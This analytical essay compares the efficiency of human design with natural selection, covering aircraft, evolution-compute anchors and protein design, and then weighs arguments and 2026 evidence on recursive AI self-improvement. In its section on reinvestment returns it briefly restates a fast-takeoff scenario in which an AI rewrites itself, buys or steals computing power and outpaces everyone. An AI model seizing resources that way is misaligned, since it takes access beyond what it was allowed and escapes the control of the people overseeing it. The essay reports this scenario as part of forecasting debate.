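speed-up = (design's improvement ÷ resource design used) ÷ (selection's improvement ÷ resource selection used)

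Speed can be measured against calendar time, which matters to a company racing a rival, or against generations, for which the engineer's equivalent is the design cycle. It can also be measured against the number of variants tried, which matters most when every prototype is expensive. Other options are energy, computation and bits of selection. Engineers who pick the best of 200 wings, for example, apply about 7.6 bits of selection (log₂ 200).

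In the 1998 mailing-list debate among Finney and colleagues, one participant argued that an AI would change fast because it could pass on improvements acquired during its life. Hanson agreed that this would be faster, other things being equal, but replied, "how fast and is all else really equal, that's what's at issue."

### Powered flight, counted three ways

Nobody has measured how efficiently the first birds flew. If we assume that selection matched the engineers' 15-fold gain between the first birds and the albatross, the improvements cancel, and the speed-up is the amount of the resource that selection used divided by the amount the engineers used.

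McMasters and Cummings date the first flying birds to more than 100 million years ago. The table also assumes a five-year generation and a lineage of a million birds. It uses the Wright brothers' pace for the engineers, which was one full-size machine a year and about 200 model wings in two months.

| Resource | Birds | Aircraft, 1903 to 1989 | Speed-up from design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 100 million years | 86 years | 1.2 million |
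| Generations or design cycles | 20 million | 86 | 230,000 |
| Variants tried, if one team worked at the Wrights' pace | 20 trillion | 100,000 | 200 million |
| Variants tried, if a thousand teams did | 20 trillion | 100 million | 200,000 |

The answers in the last two rows differ by a factor of a thousand only because the rows use different guesses for the number of teams. A better guess would be hard to make, partly because it is unclear whether a computer simulation counts as a trial.

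The size of the gain matters much less. If the first birds were only as efficient as the Wright Flyer, selection improved their efficiency about 50-fold, which is 5.7 doublings instead of 3.9. Every figure in the last column would then fall by about a third.

The first row also compares 86 years with 100 million years. Measured rates of change are lower over longer intervals, so some of the 1.2 million ratio is due to the difference in interval length rather than the engineers' speed.

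### The goal

Natural selection acted on many albatross traits besides flight efficiency. Suppose it was improving 1,000 traits, from eyesight to eggshells, while engineers improved ten features of aircraft. If all improvements count equally, selection made a hundred times as many, and design's speed-up in calendar time falls from 1.2 million to 12,000. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows how many traits to count.

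A different single measure can make the gain from design look larger or smaller. The Wright Flyer weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot and a 747-400 can take off at nearly 400 tonnes, so engineers increased the weight of aeroplanes more than a thousandfold. Natural selection favours the ability to reproduce, and by that measure aeroplanes have not improved since 1903, because they still cannot copy themselves.

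### The starting point

The Wrights relied on what natural selection had already produced. They could see from birds that something heavier than air can fly, and they had human brains, which evolved from nervous systems that first appeared roughly 600 million years ago. If that time counts toward the design of aircraft, aircraft took 600 million years, compared with 100 million for birds, and design was six times slower than selection.

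That counts too much time against one invention, because people use their brains for everything else as well. If the time were divided equally among a million inventions, each would be assigned 600 years, and the speed-up would be about 146,000. But the time counted for birds is also incomplete, since the first birds inherited muscles, lungs and bones. If both processes are timed from the origin of life, more than 3.5 billion years ago, they took about equally long and the speed-up is about one.

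Whether the comparison should include the evolution of the human brain depends on the question. An estimate of how soon engineers will improve the next airliner can leave it out, because the brain already exists. The question of whether design could have replaced natural selection has to include it, because without selection there would have been no designers.

### The stopping point

The table's calculation for birds is based on steady improvement over 100 million years, but they may have reached roughly an albatross's efficiency early on and stayed there. If they took only 10 million years to reach it, the speed-up in calendar time falls to a factor of 120,000.

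The engineers' time has the opposite problem. Like the time for Yudkowsky's programmer, it ends at the first copy, here when the first 747-400 entered service. If airlines took another 30 years to replace their older aircraft, counting those years would bring the engineers' time to 116 years. That lowers the speed-up by only about a quarter, but for a small invention that takes a week to design and ten years to spread, counting the spread would lower it by a factor of more than 500.

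### The cost of the brain in computation

In her 2020 report, Cotra estimated how much computation it took to evolve the human brain, measured in FLOP, the single arithmetic operations computers perform. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes her derivation. Neurons have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds. She assumed that about 10²¹ animals with tiny nervous systems, like those of nematode worms, were alive at any moment, each performing about 10,000 operations a second. That gives 10²⁵ operations a second, and about 10⁴¹ over the whole period.

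Cotra called this the evolution anchor. She used it as a high estimate of the computation needed to train an AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution, and gave it a weight of 10% in her forecast.

Designers' own thinking involves very little computation by comparison. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, Cotra had a separate "lifetime anchor" for the computation a human brain performs as it matures. At her figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second, thirty years of thought come to about 10²⁴ operations. A million engineers thinking for thirty years would perform 10³⁰, a hundred-billionth of the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹. Even divided among the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived, the evolution anchor comes to 10³⁰ operations each, a million times what one brain performs in thirty years. A textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, describes evolution as a kind of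 "pre-training" for the brain.

The 10⁴¹ figure, though, probably does not measure the effort of a search. A worm's neurons steered the worm, and selection acted on the result only to the extent that it affected how many offspring the worm had. The count would also be zero for the evolution of leaves, since plants have no neurons. It therefore cannot serve as a general denominator for selection.

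Sempere objected that the estimate leaves out the environment. Neurons respond to stimuli, so rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating a world, just as the Go program AlphaGo has to keep track of the board. He did not know how detailed the world would have to be. A world like that of the video game Minecraft needs about 500 billion operations a second, which over 10¹⁶ seconds adds a negligible 5 × 10²⁷ operations. A faithful copy of the Earth might need far more. One commenter on the forum version of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* thought the animals might only need to play fairly simple games for an enormously long time.

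Later estimates differ widely. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft from a 2023 mentorship programme, collected several and added their own:

| Basis of the estimate | Operations |
|---|---|
| Neurons of all animals (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ |
| Energy from the Sun, used as efficiently as the human body computes | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Energy from the Sun, used as efficiently as the brain computes | 6 × 10⁴⁰ |
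| Energy from the Sun, used at the theoretical limit of efficiency (Ege Erdil) | 10⁴⁵ |
| Cotra's figure, with an allowance for luck (Erdil) | up to 10⁴⁷ |
| Simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule (a blogger) | 10⁶⁰ |

The comparison allows for luck because people can only ask this question on a planet where intelligence evolved, and it may have evolved unusually quickly on Earth.

The figures in the middle rows are hard to reproduce, though they appear to support Cotra's figure independently. A computer as efficient as a 20-watt brain could perform about 10⁴⁷ operations with all the sunlight that reached the Earth in 10¹⁶ seconds. That is more than a million times Ahuja and Schmidt's result, so they seem to have counted only a tiny share of the sunlight.

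They usefully distinguish what evolution took from what people would need to rerun it. The last row, like Sempere's objection, is about a rerun. The environment adds nothing to a historical estimate, because the weather, for example, did not have to be simulated.

The anchor affected the forecast less than the debate about it suggests. Astral Codex Ten puts the anchor at 10⁴⁵, ten thousand times Cotra's own figure, but also finds that her highest and lowest anchors cancel out. Keeping only the estimate based on a human brain doing tasks of hours to days would barely change her result. A harsher reply on the forum LessWrong, *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, argues that estimating the computation AI would need was the hard part of the forecast and that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

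### "500 million years of evolution"

One claim from protein design gives a number of years, although nobody measured a search. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) introduced ESM3, a model trained on proteins much as a chatbot is trained on text. The team used it to design esmGFP, a new green fluorescent protein related to those that make some jellyfish glow.

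esmGFP is a protein made of 229 amino acids. The closest known protein, tagRFP, has the same amino acid at 58% of the positions, which leaves 96 differences. To convert this into years, Hayes and colleagues compared pairs of six natural fluorescent proteins from corals and their relatives, whose family tree other biologists had dated. They counted the time between two species as twice the time since their last common ancestor, because both lineages had been changing since then. They then fitted a straight line to the results, with 100% identity at zero years, and the line gave more than 500 million years for 58% identity.

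By the paper's own method, the figure represents two lineages changing side by side for about 250 million years each. The line also doesn't account for whether a protein works. A version of tagRFP with 96 random changes would almost certainly not glow, but the line would still give it 500 million years. A random string of amino acids would match tagRFP at about 5% of positions, which the line converts to 1.1 billion years, although a computer can produce such a string instantly.

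Those years also don't measure how strongly selection favoured a different protein. Corals gain nothing from having a protein that differs from those of other corals. Selection presumably removed many changes that spoiled the glow, while others accumulated because they did little harm. Biologists can accumulate such changes much faster. *An experimental phylogeny to benchmark ancestral sequence reconstruction* describes how researchers grew a family tree of fluorescent proteins in the laboratory from one gene. They mutated it at random, usually kept one variant from each round, and ended with 19 "modern" proteins in several colours and 833 mutations across the tree. Only 372 of those mutations changed an amino acid, and no single branch carried all of them.

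Counting what ESM3 and its users did gives a better idea of the effort:

- ESM3 first generated about 38,000 protein shapes, then 92,000 sequences for the best of them, and then 67,000 refined designs.
- The researchers made 88 of these in the laboratory. About 17 glowed, according to *Multimodal diffusion for joint design of protein sequence and structure*. One was unusually far from any known protein, but it was 50 times dimmer than natural ones and took a week to start glowing properly.
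- Starting from that protein, ESM3 produced another 6,300 candidates. The researchers made 90 of them, and the best was esmGFP, which after two days was about as bright as natural proteins.

The search involved roughly 200,000 candidates on a computer and 178 laboratory tests. The result is impressive because a few random mutations are usually enough to stop the protein from glowing, and earlier engineers had rarely changed more than 20% of it while keeping it working.

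ESM3 also got much of its information from the evolution it supposedly simulated. EvolutionaryScale, the company that built it, trained the largest version on 2.78 billion natural proteins, using about 10²⁴ operations, and designed esmGFP with a smaller version. The researchers gave the model seven amino acids and part of the shape of a natural fluorescent protein, and ranked the designs partly by their resemblance to 71 natural fluorescent proteins.

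EvolutionaryScale partly concedes the problem in *ESM3*, which calls an ordinary analysis of esmGFP's ancestry "paradoxical" because the protein arose outside nature. In Live Science's *'ChatGPT moment for biology'*, Tiffany Taylor of the University of Bath pointed out that the claim covers only individual proteins and leaves out the many stages of selection that produced the diversity of life. A coral's protein has to work in a living coral, whereas esmGFP only had to glow when bacteria made it in a laboratory.

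Calculating a speed-up from this case would require estimating how many corals lived while their proteins diverged and comparing that number with the 178 tests. Even then, the two processes would have selected for different things, because the researchers wanted a protein unlike any known one and natural selection never favored corals for that.

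## What the argument implies for AI that improves itself

Vinge and Yudkowsky compared design with selection to predict what would happen once machines became the designers. I. J. Good, who had worked on early computers with Alan Turing, had already published such a prediction in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow once a machine surpassed every person at intellectual work, including the design of machines.

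His argument supports the claim that each machine could improve on the last, but it doesn't show how large the improvement would be. If a machine that scores 100 on some scale designs one that scores 110, and each later gain is half the one before, every new machine is better than its designer but none reaches 120. An explosion requires the further premise that the gains don't shrink.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argued that natural selection, though slow and blind, improved the brains of human ancestors at a rate that did not fall, and that engineers should find the same improvements no harder to make than selection did. If so, an AI that used each improvement to find the next (recursive self-improvement) should improve faster and faster.

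### The return on reinvestment

Yudkowsky expresses the disagreement with a number from nuclear physics, *k*. In a pile of uranium, a neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons, and *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each one leads to. For an AI, *k* is the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement makes possible. If the first improvement is worth ten points, the total gain depends on *k* like this:

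| *k* | Total gain after 10 rounds | Total gain after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 points | 20 points |
| 0.9 | 65 | 99 |
| 1 | 100 | 500 |
| 1.1 | 159 | 11,600 |

Yudkowsky describes three cases. If *k* is below 1, self-improvement fizzles out, perhaps because each further gain takes exponentially more computing power. If *k* is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up a world economy that already grows exponentially. He attributes this view roughly to Hanson, though he adds that Hanson hasn't confirmed it. If *k* is far above 1, one AI rewrites its own software, buys or steals more computing power, and soon surpasses everyone.

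The time each round takes matters as much as *k*. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago brought a pile to a *k* of 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. About 0.6% of the neutrons were released late, by the decay of fission products, and without them the reaction would have died out. If all the neutrons had been released immediately and *k* had been the same, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast.

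An AI's improvements also arrive at different speeds. Editing code might take hours, while building a chip factory takes years. Yudkowsky points out that an investment returning 0.1% an hour is much better than one returning a hundredfold in a year, if the gains can be reinvested. Over a year, 0.1% an hour compounds to about 6,300-fold. The intelligence explosion he describes therefore needs a high *k* from the quick improvements alone.

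### The evidence from human ancestors

Yudkowsky's evidence against shrinking gains comes from the fossil record. Selection took roughly 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million more to reach *Homo sapiens*. He argues that if each improvement to the brain had been much harder than the last, the second interval should have been far longer. Brain size also grew at a steady or slightly increasing rate.

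He adds that strongly diminishing returns should have let other species catch up. Millions of species are poisonous, and none has far better poison than all its rivals. If complex grammar had been much harder to evolve than simple language, chimpanzees should have had time to evolve simple language while human ancestors were still evolving complex grammar.

One objection is that selection on brains probably grew stronger, so the later gains may have taken much more selection than the dates suggest. Yudkowsky accepts that it grew stronger, but replies that a mutation with a tiny advantage almost never spreads, so the mutations that did spread must each have helped appreciably. Genes that depend on one another also have to spread in sequence, which limits how much stronger selection can achieve in a few hundred thousand generations. He thinks this is why human brains still look like enlarged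 chimpanzee brains.

The reply is only partly convincing. It limits how small each successful step can be, but not how rare such steps become. It also measures steps by the number of offspring they bring, and a slightly better talker might attract many more mates without being much better at solving problems. Yudkowsky concedes that mate choice could inflate the apparent gains this way. Some of the gap between people and chimpanzees also comes from accumulated knowledge, a point Yudkowsky and Hanson debated.

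Even if he is right about the fossils, the consequence depends on the exact shape of the curve. Let *W* be the total effort spent so far and *I* the resulting intelligence. Under natural selection, *W* grows at a roughly constant rate. In an AI that improves itself, *W* would grow at a rate proportional to *I*.

| Returns to effort | Progress under steady selection | Progress when intelligence supplies the effort |
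|---|---|---|
| *I* = log *W* | Slows down | Still slows down |
| *I* = *W* | Constant | Exponential |
| *I* = *W*² | Speeds up | Becomes infinite in a finite time |

Yudkowsky reads the fossil record as linear or moderately better than linear, and he thinks stronger selection could explain the apparent acceleration. That puts human evolution close to the second row. Exponential growth could still be dramatic, but the fossils don't show whether an AI's doubling time would be an hour or a century.

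### Whether engineers find the same steps easier

Yudkowsky also claims that, at every level of intelligence, the next step should be no harder for engineers than it was for selection, because engineers have foresight. He gives the wheel as an example. He finds selection's long head start less intimidating because each helpful mutation spreads so slowly.

He tests the claim by imagining a history in which engineers need 80 years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*. He would be "astonished" by this, because selection had done nearly all the work before *Homo erectus*. He admits that this history is logically possible, since every step could be easier for engineers than for selection and the last steps could still be relatively hard, but he sees no reason to expect it.

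Part of the claim is sound because an engineer can always imitate selection by making random changes and keeping the best. But this may take as many resources as selection used. The earlier comparison assumed that birds had 20 trillion lives in which to improve their flight, and no laboratory could build that many aircraft. Engineers therefore have an easier task only where their predictions or cheap tests make up for having far fewer trials.

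The AI systems of 2026 also haven't gained abilities in the order that animals did. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve its models. A person who could do the first would not necessarily find the second so much harder, and no animal can do either. If engineers have reached parts of human ability without first reproducing the abilities of *Homo erectus*, the fossil record is weak evidence of which steps are still difficult for them.

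### What a better designer would change again

Human designers differed from natural selection in at least three ways: they had a new search method (prediction), a new channel of inheritance (learning from others) and a shorter design cycle. Inferring that better designers will outdo us because we outdid selection assumes that AI would repeat a change of that size, which has to be checked for each of the three differences.

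| | From selection to people | From people to AI | From AI to better AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search method | No prediction, then some | Prediction of a similar kind | Better prediction |
| Inheritance | Genes, then imitation and writing | Exact copies of a trained system | Probably no new channel |
| Clock | Generations, then days or minutes | Faster thought, same wait for experiments | The same again |

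Better prediction could still save many trials. In the earlier example with 1,000 possible changes, a designer who predicted perfectly would need one test. A designer whose shortlist contains the answer half the time needs 255, and one whose shortlist always contains it needs about six. A better AI could therefore save the most trials in fields where people guess badly.

AI research seems to be such a field. According to The Decoder, METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, interviewed two people who compete to speed up the training of a small language model, and they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Models may already guess somewhat better than people in this field. In a test by Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time.

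AI already has a new channel of inheritance. A person spends two decades growing up and learning before doing any research, whereas a company can copy a trained model in full, as many times as it has computers to run the copies. The first AI researcher has this advantage as much as a later, more capable one, so copying can speed up progress once, but not again at each step.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope makes a related objection in his 2023 post *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (the "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical sudden leap in an AI's abilities). He argues that evolution worked on the genes that build brains. Each brain's own learning was far more productive, but it was lost at death. In his account, human abilities jumped when culture began to preserve that learning. AI developers already train a network's knowledge directly and keep the result, so they have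 no similar loss of learning to fix.

Pope is right that this part of human history can't simply happen again. But today's models retain little from the work they do after training. If a model could keep what it learned from every task and share it with every copy, it would gain something like a new channel. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) mentions algorithms that would allow this as a breakthrough that AI might find.

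The clock is the least promising of the three. An AI can think faster, but experiments are a large part of AI research, and the time they take limits the gain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research computing on experiments and 10% on the final training of its models.

### Growth modes

Hanson also expects a very large speed-up, but he derives it from the history of the economy. In papers from 1998 and 2008 he treated the past as a series of growth modes, each with its own doubling time. The doubling times are approximate, and the first is for the size of the largest animal brains, not the economy.

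| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunting and gathering | 250,000 years | about 140 times |
| Farming | 900 years | about 280 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 60 times |

If growth sped up by another factor of 60 to 280, the world economy would double every three weeks to three months. Yudkowsky reports that Hanson's 1998 forecast was a doubling time of between a month and a year. On this view the change would be drastic, but the whole economy would grow together, so no single AI would necessarily leave everyone else behind.

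The first jump in the table, roughly the change from selection to people, is 140-fold, far below the billions that the programmer's afternoon suggested. But the first doubling time is for brain size and the second is for economic output, so they are hard to compare.

Yudkowsky replies that anyone who forecasts the next doubling time from this list "claims to know too much". Another forecaster could choose a different set of past events and get a different answer, and neither could show that the other had chosen badly. He admits that this reply is suspect because it amounts to "I don't know, so you can't know either". The same objection applies to his own argument, which relies on a single case, the human lineage.

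His argument about who would pull ahead is better. In his example, China's economy grew at about 8% a year while Australia's grew at 3%, because a country that is behind can cheaply import knowledge. Chimpanzees couldn't import human genes, so human ancestors kept moving further ahead of them. Whether one AI would pull ahead of the others therefore depends partly on whether its improvements spread to them.

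### Civilization and harder ideas

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made a broader objection in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence is always specialized for some environment, and that most of what a person can do comes from the surrounding civilization. Billions of people have lived, and none has designed a mind greater than their own. Science already improves itself, because discoveries give scientists better tools, and Chollet thought it progressed only linearly even though the effort put into it grew exponentially.

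Yudkowsky's 2013 paper contains an answer to the point about brains, which is that people have never been able to use the gains from farming, science or computers to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, so their history doesn't show what would happen if they could. Whether progress is linear, as Chollet claims, depends on the unit used to measure it. The number of components on a chip grew exponentially, but the same history is linear if measured in doublings.

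The philosopher David Thorstad gives a stronger version of this objection in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that bottlenecks slow any growing system, and that physical limits eventually stop it. His best evidence comes from Nicholas Bloom and other economists, who found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

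That shows that ideas became harder to find, but not that *k* was below 1. Research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while chip density doubled about 21 times over roughly the same 43 years, or about five times for each doubling of effort. If the chips had been doing the research, and research effort had grown in proportion to their density, progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find. That assumption is generous, because a chip with twice the components doesn't do twice the research, and new chips also need new factories. Thorstad's objection therefore depends on how much harder ideas become compared with how much more research each improvement makes possible.

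### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means the AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. People were involved in every area measured.

Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude models then studied how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and separate Claude models rated the level of automation, so the company was using its own product to grade that product. The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure the speed of research. If Claude instantly did the 26% of the work it leads and nothing else changed, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast.

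In August, Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and published its findings in November. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

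METR's range for the speed-up is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, writes that METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. If the pace rose by 90% and AI caused 80% of that rise, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, slightly less than a doubling. The measurement also covers only skills that are easy to test.

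Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that the doubling understates how much AI speeds up researchers' work. Progress also depends on chips and data, which AI doesn't supply directly, so research work must have become far more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. If that is right, it is also evidence of how much of the extra research effort fails to improve the models.

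OpenAI's own figures show a similarly fast but incomplete change. Between March and October 2026, the success rate of its agents working alone rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI says people remain central to the work.

### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the feedback mathematically and concludes that progress can be rapid without amplifying itself (that is, without a *k* above 1), and that it can begin to amplify itself before anyone sees an acceleration.

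Cunningham and colleagues estimate something close to *k* by multiplying three quantities:

- **Returns to research.** They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, meaning that a model of given ability needs a third of the computing to train. Research effort also triples each year, so each 1% of extra effort brings about 1% of extra efficiency, and the value is 1.
- **Gains in ability.** Each time efficiency grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.72), a model gains about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests.
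- **Gains in research.** This is the increase in research productivity from one more point on that index.

The product has to exceed 1 for AI to keep accelerating without more people or computers, so each point must raise research productivity by more than about 1/6.5, or 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain per point from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them four times as productive. The models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when the benefit was roughly zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which makes the product 0.56.

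They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it is strengthening. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But the product is sensitive to the first quantity. One estimate they cite has algorithms becoming ten times as efficient each year, which would roughly double it. The same formula gives these results for different assumptions:

| Gain in researchers' productivity | Yearly gain in efficiency | Product | Eventual pace of progress, compared with no feedback |
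|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 times | 0.28 | 1.4 times |
| 4 times | 3 times | 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 2 times | 10 times | 0.59 | 2.4 times |
| 4 times | 10 times | 1.18 | Keeps accelerating |

The last column is 1/(1 − product), the sum of all the later rounds in the *k* table. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up falls within the range of the first three rows, so a doubling of pace is about what one would expect from strong feedback that is still below the threshold. The estimate doesn't rule out the fourth row, because a system above the threshold would also pass through a doubling.

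Cunningham and colleagues expect some accelerations to be temporary. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, even a perfect optimizer can only double its speed. If AI improves one of two necessary steps, the other soon takes up nearly all the computing.

METR found signs of this in the contest to train a small language model quickly. People had made the training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR then gave six AI models the resulting code and up to $10,000 each, and they made only small further gains. In Anthropic's training-code task, which starts from unoptimized code, Claude made the code 52 times as fast. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples. A better robot reaches higher, but the model doesn't specify how many apples are further up.

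AI progress could also accelerate on only a narrow range of tasks. Code optimizations are easy to check, so AI might become very good at them, and therefore at making itself more efficient, while improving slowly at work that nobody can score. Progress in algorithms would then speed up further progress there, without a matching acceleration in medicine or engineering. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration, though discoveries in the narrow field might help in others.

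Political resistance to data centers could also slow the loop, and rising revenue could strengthen it by paying for more chips. The UK's AI Security Institute writes in its *Technical primer*, published at the end of November 2026, that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

Outsiders can't yet settle the question because AI companies hold the data. To estimate the third quantity, Cunningham and colleagues need to know how much these companies spend on running AI agents for research, but they found no public figures. METR saw better evidence inside Anthropic, but the company redacted most of it, saying it might help competitors. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that the report appeared shortly before Anthropic was due to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion.
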